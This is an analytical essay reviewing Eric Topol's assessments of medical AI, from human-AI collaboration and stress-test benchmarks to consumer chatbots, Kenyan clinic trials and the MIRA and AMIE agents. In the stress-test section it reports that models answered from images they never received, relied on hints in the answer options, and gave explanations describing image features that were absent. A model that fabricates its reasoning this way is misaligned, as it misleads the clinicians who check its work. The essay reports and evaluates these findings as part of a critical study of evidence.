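Topol and Rajpurkar wanted training to go further and teach doctors when to rely on AI and "when to trust their own judgment". This is sensible, but if Vaccaro and colleagues are right, it is hardest to teach for the tasks where doctors most need it, because a doctor who is worse than the AI at a task will also struggle to spot its mistakes.

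Their other proposal avoids that difficulty by dividing the work. Their 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology* suggested several ways to do this. In one, which Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* describes, AI handles some scans, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest, depending on how complex and clear each case is. This requires sorting the scans well, since a difficult scan that goes to the AI by mistake may have no radiologist to catch the error. There is also little direct evidence for the arrangement, as only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant.

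Topol seemed aware of this. In a press release from RSNA, the radiology society that publishes the journal, he said it was "still early for getting a definitive assessment". Rajpurkar added that neither full integration nor complete automation looked best on current evidence. These comments were much more guarded than the February post.

### Ignored advice, overreliance and lost skill

The February essay concentrated on doctors who ignore good advice from AI, but doctors can also rely on AI too much. Knowable Magazine describes a study in which even experienced radiologists became much less accurate at reading mammograms when the AI's predictions were wrong. Telling doctors to trust AI more would help with the first problem but worsen the second.

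Topol and Rajpurkar recognise both dangers in their *Radiology* editorial, and Rajpurkar described the profession as "stuck between distrust and dependence". In *Daedalus*, Topol says clinicians will need specific training to benefit from AI's accuracy and recognise its drawbacks, but he doesn't discuss overreliance separately.

Doctors' loss of skill from using AI shows only when they work without it. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* reports a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it afterwards. eWeek says that researchers call this "automation bias", but the doctors had no AI output to defer to in those procedures.

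Even with the AI on, the doctors found growths in 25.3% of procedures, fewer than before they had it. Randomised trials have found that such systems raise detection, so something else probably changed between the two periods, perhaps the mix of patients. Lost skill may therefore account for only part of the fall in detection. The study also concerned image AI, so it is weak evidence of what happens to a doctor who consults an LLM every day.

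Topol's *Daedalus* essay lists many obstacles to medical AI but doesn't mention doctors losing skills. The omission is awkward because dividing the work between doctors and AI could make that problem worse. A radiologist who no longer reads straightforward scans gets less practice at recognising what is normal, and a trainee may never get enough.

### *The Illusion of Readiness*

The evidence for Topol's more sceptical view comes from *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025). *The Illusion of Readiness* uses stress tests that change or remove parts of a question to see whether a model's right answers rest on sound reasoning. In *Daedalus*, Topol cites the September 2025 version, which was written entirely by Microsoft Research staff. He became a co-author in a later revision, and *Nature Medicine* published the work under a new title in June 2026. The scores below come from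 the September 2025 version.

Gu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question pairs a short text with at least one medical image. Clinicians agreed that 175 of the NEJM questions were impossible to answer without the images. Each of those has five options, so random guessing would score 20%.

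| Change to the questions | GPT-5, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the images from 743 NEJM questions | 80.9% → 67.6% | 80.0% → 65.0% |
| Remove the images from 1,141 *JAMA* questions | 86.6% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 74.9% |
| Remove the images from the 175 questions that need them | 66.3% → 37.7% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| Reorder the options as well (no image) | 37.7% → 32.0% | 37.1% → 33.1% |
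| Replace all four wrong options with irrelevant ones (no image) | 37.7% → 20.0% | 37.1% → 17.1% |
| Replace all four wrong options with irrelevant ones (image kept) | 66.3% → 90.9% | 67.4% → 92.6% |
| Swap the image for one that fits a different option (40 questions) | 83.3% → 51.7% | 80.8% → 47.5% |

The small drop on *JAMA* reflects the test rather than a fault in the models, because many of the answers can be worked out from the text alone. A high score there is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a scan. The 175 questions are more revealing because GPT-5 should have done no better than chance without the picture, yet it scored almost twice that. Its training data may have included some of these questions from the web, or it may have picked up hints from the set of options. When the researchers replaced the wrong options, its score fell to exactly 20%, so the original options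 evidently provided the clue.

In one example, the text consists only of the question "What is the diagnosis?" and five options: carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. Given the image, all five models shown correctly chose dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin. GPT-5 still chose it without the image, and did so again when the researchers moved that option from second place to last, so it was not simply relying on a memorized position. When they replaced carcinoid syndrome with "Unknown", the only defensible answer without the image, GPT-5 switched to porphyria. GPT-4o, an older model, replied that it couldn't see an image and asked for a description.

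Then the researchers put in pictures of the other diseases. GPT-5 correctly changed its answer for endocarditis and lichen planus, but misidentified porphyria as dermatomyositis.

Gu and colleagues interpret some of their results too harshly. They say that models "fail to revise predictions" after an image swap, but a model that always kept its old answer would have scored zero, and GPT-5 was right about half the time. They acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read. Reordering the options lowered GPT-5's score by ten questions out of 175 without images and raised it by eight with them. They treat the drop as a sign of shortcuts and attribute the gain partly to chance, although the two are nearly the same size.

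The table also has good evidence that the models do use images. When the wrong answer options were irrelevant, GPT-5 scored 20.0% without the picture and 90.9% with it.

The newer models readily made diagnoses from images they hadn't been given, which is the finding that matters most for patients. The instruction to reply only with one of the options encouraged this. GPT-4o often declined anyway, which a doctor would consider the right response. It scored 3.4% on the 175 questions because a benchmark that counts only correct answers rewards guessing.

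Gu and colleagues also read the models' explanations and found correct answers supported by descriptions of features that were not in the image. A doctor who checks an answer by reading the model's explanation could therefore be reassured by a false description.

### The objection that the models were out of date

*Nature Medicine* published the work nine months after the first version. By then, developers had released newer models than the ones it tested, so critics could fairly say the results were out of date. Topol replied that if newer models perform better, somebody needs to show it and publish the results quickly.

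He is right to put the burden of proof on companies, because a company that sells a model to hospitals is better placed to test it than its critics are. Gu and colleagues' results also suggest that progress is uneven. Models improved from one generation to the next, even under the harder conditions, but GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o at writing chest X-ray reports. On a measure of whether a report contains the right clinical findings, GPT-5 scored 0.140 and GPT-4o 0.153, while MedVERSA, a specialised medical model, scored 0.273.

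*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max, and altered the wording of cases instead of the images. Emotional language cut GPT-5's score on the study's own index from 6.53 to 3.98. In five of 40 cases, contradictory information led GPT-5 to abandon a correct judgement while the other three models kept theirs. All four recognised urgent cases about equally well, and the altered wording hardly affected this. So models of similar standing vary a lot in fragility, and a hospital would need results for the particular model it plans to use.

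### Whether the two views conflict

The two studies mostly measure different things. The GPT-4 trial tested who reasons better about a complete written case, while the stress tests examined whether a high score shows that a model can cope when information is missing or misleading. A model can do well in the trial and badly on the stress tests. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft co-wrote both studies.

The stress tests also don't discredit GPT-4's 92% score. The trial used unpublished cases and free-text answers, so the model couldn't have relied on memorised questions or hints from the options.

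The conclusions Topol draws in his February post and from *The Illusion of Readiness* are in tension. If good scores on tidy cases don't show that a model is ready for patients, they are also weak grounds for thinking that a doctor's involvement makes care worse, and the February post relied heavily on such scores. *The Illusion of Readiness* mostly tested models on multiple-choice questions with images, but Topol cites it for a verdict on LLMs in medicine generally. It shows that benchmarks can't establish readiness, not that the models fail in clinics. His verdict follows only if developers must prove that a model is safe before doctors use it widely. Topol plainly believes that, and it is a reasonable standard for medicine.

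### Bias and health inequities

None of these scores measures whether a model works equally well for everyone, and Topol had already warned of bias in the 2023 *Nature* paper he co-wrote. In *Daedalus* he writes that he has argued AI can reduce health inequities, but that AI systems are "likely to exacerbate them" without deliberate efforts to make the systems fair.

A clinic with no specialist may gain a great deal from a program that is right most of the time, even if the program is less accurate for its patients than for the people best represented in the training data. Care at the clinic would improve, but the gap in care between its patients and those elsewhere might still widen.

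Topol's evidence is stronger for the benefits. He cites a study of nearly 40,000 visits to 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi, in which clinicians with an AI tool made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. The study is also a counterexample to the February essay, because doctors with AI did better than doctors alone, and with real patients. He adds that similar results have followed for tuberculosis, childhood cancer and other conditions in poorer countries, but he cites only the Nairobi study for the whole passage.

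Topol cites nothing to support his warning that AI will probably widen inequities. The warning is plausible, because models learn from records of unequal care. But the Nairobi result, as he reports it, compares clinicians with and without the tool, and doesn't show whether poorer or sicker patients benefited as much as the rest.

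## Consumer chatbots, medical agents and the demand for trials, 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health and Anthropic introduced Claude for Healthcare, which let people use chatbots for their own health questions and records. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, gave ChatGPT ten years of data from his Apple Watch. According to Hiltzik's *AI isn't ready to be your doctor yet*, the chatbot's warning about Fowler's heart was so dire that he went to his cardiologist, who found him in excellent health. Topol reviewed the data too and called the warning "baseless". He also thought little of the health grade that Anthropic's chatbot gave Fowler.

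One reporter's experience illustrates a harm that exam questions don't measure, though it can't show how often this happens. A false alarm can cause a healthy person worry and lead to extra appointments. Topol told Hiltzik that a mistake of this kind could set off "a pretty severe anxiety attack". He blamed companies racing to be first, and said chatbots should meet the same clinical standards as "a drug, a device, a diagnostic". American rules may not require that. The Food and Drug Administration exempts products meant for patient education rather than diagnosis, and this exemption could cover a chatbot that doesn't name a disease.

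Topol, who calls himself an AI optimist, was worried partly about the technology's reputation. He said the public doesn't distinguish one chatbot from another, so a few horror stories could discredit them all.

### Missed emergencies

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health's triage on case vignettes that ranged from sore throats to emergencies. Ranji reports in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that in more than half of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeking care within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed it immediately. Topol publicised the study in his newsletter and called many of the errors blatant, citing diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood, and impending respiratory failure.

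The oncologists who reviewed GPT-4's draft messages in 2024 found the same weakness in judging urgency. ChatGPT Health did better when the vignette included vital signs or laboratory results, but someone deciding at home whether to go to hospital often has neither. The vignettes were also written to test the system, so the results do not show how often it fails among its users.

In a randomised trial, Bean and colleagues gave members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked what care, if any, they would seek. Some participants could consult an LLM, and the others used whatever they normally would. The LLMs diagnosed and triaged well when given the scenarios directly, but their accuracy fell dramatically when people described the scenarios to them. According to Ranji, users left out information or misread the replies, while the models overweighted single terms and gave inconsistent answers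 to similar symptoms.

The two studies suggest different remedies. ChatGPT Health misjudged the vignette even with all the details, so its judgement needs to improve. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the models had the medical knowledge but lacked facts about the case, which a chatbot that asked good questions might have obtained. However, the participants were only imagining their illnesses. People in real pain might describe it better, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

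### "The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation"

In spring 2026, Topol brought these findings together in *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, arguing that medicine was adopting untested AI while neglecting tools that had been tested. Image AI remains outside standard practice despite randomised trials, including 44 in colonoscopy alone, while LLMs have spread without such evidence. In an American Medical Association survey of 1,700 doctors that March, 72% used generative AI and 35% used it for direct patient care. Estimates of the share of the public who had asked a chatbot about health in the past year ranged from 32% to 73%.

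Topol concluded that there is "very little evidence" that LLMs improve health outcomes. An editorial in *Nature Medicine* had prompted the essay. In *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article Warning Against Medical AI*, Tangermann quotes the editorial's complaint that claims of clinical impact are multiplying with "no clear agreement" on how much evidence they need.

The contrast between image AI and LLMs is less sharp than Topol makes it, because he judges them by different standards. He credits image AI with better accuracy and risk assessment, but wants LLMs to improve patient outcomes. The Swedish mammography trial of about 106,000 women is among his best examples of tested AI. Its full results appeared in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) and can be compared with two studies of an LLM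 in Kenyan clinics.

| Study | Detection, errors or records | Measure closest to patients' health |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish mammography trial | AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, standard screening 73.8% | 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, not statistically significant |
| Kenyan quality-improvement study, 2025 | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the LLM | 3.8% of patients not feeling better with the LLM, 4.3% without, not statistically significant |
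| Kenyan randomised trial, 2026 | Clinicians with the LLM more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan | Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the LLM, 2.0% without, not statistically significant |

In all three, the intermediate measure improved, but the measure most directly tied to patients' health did not clearly change. The mammography result is still the most convincing, because it is well understood how finding a cancer earlier leads to better treatment, and deaths from breast cancer take many years to count. But by the standard Topol applies to LLMs, the benefit of image AI isn't fully proven either.

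Some of his other image examples are weaker. He wants hospitals to use a program that found 73% of hidden pancreatic cancers, while radiologists found 39%, and he is frustrated that nobody routinely screens retinal photographs for signs of heart disease or Parkinson's. He doesn't discuss false alarms, which matter a great deal when a program checks every scan for a rare cancer. For Parkinson's, it is also unclear what a patient would do with a warning years in advance.

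### The Kenyan clinics

Topol named two exceptions to the lack of real-world evidence on LLMs. One was a single-centre randomised trial in which ophthalmologists diagnosed 92.2% of cases correctly with AI and 75.4% without it, which is again a measure of accuracy. The other was a study of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya.

The Kenyan research comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi where most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues describe the tool, AI Consult, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). It runs in the background of the electronic record and checks what the clinician has typed each time they leave a field such as symptoms, diagnosis or medication. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can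 ignore. The clinician must read a red alert before continuing the visit, but still makes the final decision.

Topol cited this study of nearly 40,000 visits in *Daedalus*. Independent physicians judged the errors by reading the clinicians' notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. Some of the apparent fall in errors may therefore reflect better record-keeping. Korom and colleagues included staff of both Penda and OpenAI, whose GPT-4o powered the tool, but they prominently reported the disappointing result from the follow-up calls.

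On 26 June 2026, after Topol's essay, *Nature Medicine* published a stricter test of the tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Their main measure was a direct health outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

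The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the LLM, but the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the LLM, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. They found no sign that the tool caused harm and concluded that any benefit is probably modest. Only about one patient in 50 had a treatment failure, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect.

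Their review of 1,000 red alerts suggests one reason better advice might not have reached patients. Experts rated about 92% of the alerts safe and appropriate or mostly so, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases. The experts judged the clinician's decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6% of cases. This resembles the neglect of good advice that Topol and Rajpurkar had blamed in 2025. Another possibility is that many of these patients had infections that would have cleared up whatever the clinician did.

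So the best outcome trial of an LLM in these clinics supports Topol's claim that there is "very little evidence", although there was closer to none when he wrote.

### Uses that Topol accepts without trials

Topol demands proof for LLMs in diagnosis and treatment, but he doesn't want a trial for every use. In the "Paradox" essay he supports LLMs for summarising charts, finding research papers, handling insurance approvals, explaining bills, and helping patients prepare for visits or understand a diagnosis. He regards these uses as an extension of web search.

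This rule is workable for hospitals but harder to apply to a chatbot. His list of acceptable uses includes reviewing laboratory results for patients. Fowler made a similar request, for help with data he already had, and received a frightening assessment of his heart. A patient can move from one kind of use to the other with a single follow-up question.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, welcomed the essay. In *Have LLMs improved patient outcomes?*, he notes that Topol tends to be more bullish about medical AI than he is, and says the essay's conclusion fits his own warning against trusting chatbots for medical advice. He too expects AI to be a major boon to medicine someday. But his subtitle, "A new review suggests otherwise", overstates Topol's finding, which was that few studies had measured outcomes, leaving open whether LLMs have improved them.

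### MIRA and AMIE

Topol published his next long assessment, *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, on 17 June 2026, the same day *Nature* published papers on two medical agents, LLM systems that take steps on their own. He saw the agents as a move from narrow help with diagnosis to managing a patient's whole course of care.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of MIRA, an AI agent that works inside a copy of a hospital's record system, on more than 500 real emergency department cases. A second AI agent played the patient and answered from the clinical notes. MIRA questioned it, ordered tests from more than 85,000 possible actions, interpreted the results, and then prescribed drugs, scheduled operations or arranged admission.

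Its diagnoses were right in 87.8% of cases, compared with 78.1% for physicians. Topol's figures match those in the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). He attributes the physicians' score to four board-certified doctors, while the release describes a panel of six. Either way, the group is very small to represent the profession, as he says himself.

MIRA's lead over the doctors varied considerably by condition. It identified every case of appendicitis, while the doctors identified 88%, and it also led clearly on pancreatitis. In comments collected by Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), the mathematician Wei Xing points out that these conditions have clear test results. The gap was smallest for pneumonia and urinary infections, which are very common in emergency departments and were the hardest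 conditions for both MIRA and the doctors. MIRA also ordered nearly twice as many blood tests as the doctors, so it may have been more accurate partly because it had more information. Midhun Parakkal Unni raises the possibility that the underlying model had already been trained on published work based on the same patient database.

Topol mentions the extra blood tests but thinks a large reduction in scans made up for them. He attributes MIRA's higher rate of hospital admissions to its lack of economic incentives. This explanation is doubtful because the doctors in the comparison were working through old cases and had no money at stake either, although habits from their jobs may have carried over. The higher rate could equally reflect excess caution.

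The AMIE paper, by Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, extends Google's earlier work on taking a history by text chat. One agent talks to the patient while a slower one in the background reads long clinical guidelines, drafts four treatment plans and merges them into one. The researchers compared the system with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios, each with a patient actor and three visits. Overall, AMIE managed patients at least as well as the doctors did. By the third visit, according to Topol, raters approved of 98% of AMIE's plans and 81% of the doctors', and rated its treatments as precise in 95% of cases, compared with 67% for the doctors.

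### Topol's objections

Topol thought these results were preliminary. The cases were "clean", with complete data, whereas data from real patients has gaps and contradictions. Both systems used only text, so they missed tone of voice, body language and the medical images themselves. MIRA's cases covered eight conditions, and AMIE's three visits took place about two days apart, which few American patients could arrange.

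The AI system AMIE produced plans that agreed with guidelines 100% of the time, compared with 86% for the doctors' plans. Topol objected that guidelines describe most patients but don't account for an individual's fears, costs or past experience. He added that many are based on expert opinion, and wrote that following them too closely "may presage the loss of the art of medicine".

AMIE had access to the guidelines and the scenarios were designed around them, so high agreement with them is close to what its developers built it to produce. The measure of precision has a similar weakness. In Topol's example, a doctor wrote "give an antibiotic" while AMIE specified amoxicillin, the dose, the duration and a check for penicillin allergy. The doctor presumably knew the dose and would have had to enter it in a real prescription.

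But Topol's objection doesn't establish that the doctors were practicing the art of medicine. A doctor may depart from a guideline because the patient can't afford the drug, or because the doctor has forgotten what it recommends. A study with actors can't easily distinguish between these reasons, and the AI's consistency would be an improvement over a doctor's forgetfulness.

### AMIE with clinic patients

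By then, Google had tried AMIE on patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 people chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care practice. The patients' doctors could read the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the appointment. A physician watched every chat and could stop it if, for example, the patient seemed at risk of harm.

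No supervisor had to stop a chat. Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors stepped in three times with a remark or correction, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports as many as six times. The study had so few patients, and excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints, that it could easily have missed an uncommon but serious failure.

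Among the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. These figures may somewhat overstate its accuracy, because in 52 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and the doctor who made it may have read AMIE's suggestions first.

In the "Paradox" essay, Topol summarised the comparison with doctors as "on par". This is fair for the quality of the diagnoses and the safety and appropriateness of the plans, since blinded raters found no significant difference in these. But he left out that the raters found the doctors' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective. Xing criticises the later *Nature* paper for the same omission, as it went back to using actors without addressing this result.

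### General models and specialised systems

Xing also questions whether AMIE's medical design explains its scores. On one benchmark in the *Nature* paper, general models with no special clinical training did about as well as AMIE. The version of AMIE used in the Boston clinic was Google's general Gemini 2.5 with elaborate instructions and no further medical training. MIRA also ran on a general model, GPT-4o.

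In 2023, by contrast, Google's researchers had to adapt PaLM to make its answers to patients acceptable. If general models keep improving, a hospital might gain little from buying a specialised one. But in the stress tests that Topol later co-authored, the specialised MedVERSA wrote much better chest X-ray reports than GPT-5. Specialised training may still help where the task depends on reading images, and connecting a system to patient records or current guidelines can be valuable whichever model it uses.

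### The case for AI alone

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and two colleagues argue that medicine is wrong to assume doctors should stay in charge. They claim that generative AI already rivals or beats doctors at taking histories, listing diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by guideline and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as models improve and doctors lose skills. Once AI alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, they say, a doctor who corrects it will tend to make its decisions worse. They predict that autonomous AI will be ready for some medical work by 2030.

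The argument resembles the one Topol and Rajpurkar made in February 2025 and draws on the same analysis of 106 experiments. Its other evidence, as summarised in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), varies in quality. In one comparison, a Microsoft system solved difficult cases about four times as often as doctors, but the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A small part of the evidence involves patients. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 for standard care. This was a real clinical gain, though the task was narrow and had a clear target.

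Two of the four have money at stake. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, and Neal Khosla is Curai's chief executive. This is a reason to check their choice of studies, though it doesn't make the studies wrong. In the essay, the four concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that models can be unpredictable under adversarial testing.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, answered in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) by asking whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them. Many people wouldn't, but that doesn't show which treatment works better. Robert Wachter, whose book the *JAMA* essay criticises, gave a more considered reply in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). He agrees that AI will learn to make sense of messy real cases, but thinks patients will still value what doctors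 offer beyond diagnosis and choice of treatment.

*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* distinguishes the process of care, such as following a guideline, from its outcome. Decades of efforts to improve hospitals have shown that better process scores don't guarantee better outcomes, and Ranji cites the Kenyan trial as a recent example. The trial shows that a rise in the rated quality of care may reveal little about patients' recovery. It can't be used to judge how an autonomous system would have performed, because it tested an LLM advising clinicians who often ignored it.

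The Boston study also complicates the *JAMA* argument. Most of the doctors who returned a survey had read AMIE's transcript before the visit, so the raters were in effect comparing AMIE alone with doctors who had its help. The doctors' diagnoses were about as good as AMIE's, and their plans were more practical. The doctors could also examine the patient, which AMIE could not, and they would have that advantage in any clinic.

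Topol had described a better test in his June essay, a randomised trial comparing patients' outcomes with AI alone, clinicians alone, and the two together. Emanuel and his co-authors would predict that AI alone does best. Topol doubted that such a trial would happen soon, because the models are still improving quickly and one would be hard to fund and run. The Kenyan researchers enrolled their patients in less than three months, which suggests that size need not be the obstacle, but their results took almost another year to appear. They also never had to leave a patient to an AI with no clinician present, as the AI-alone arm of Topol's trial would.
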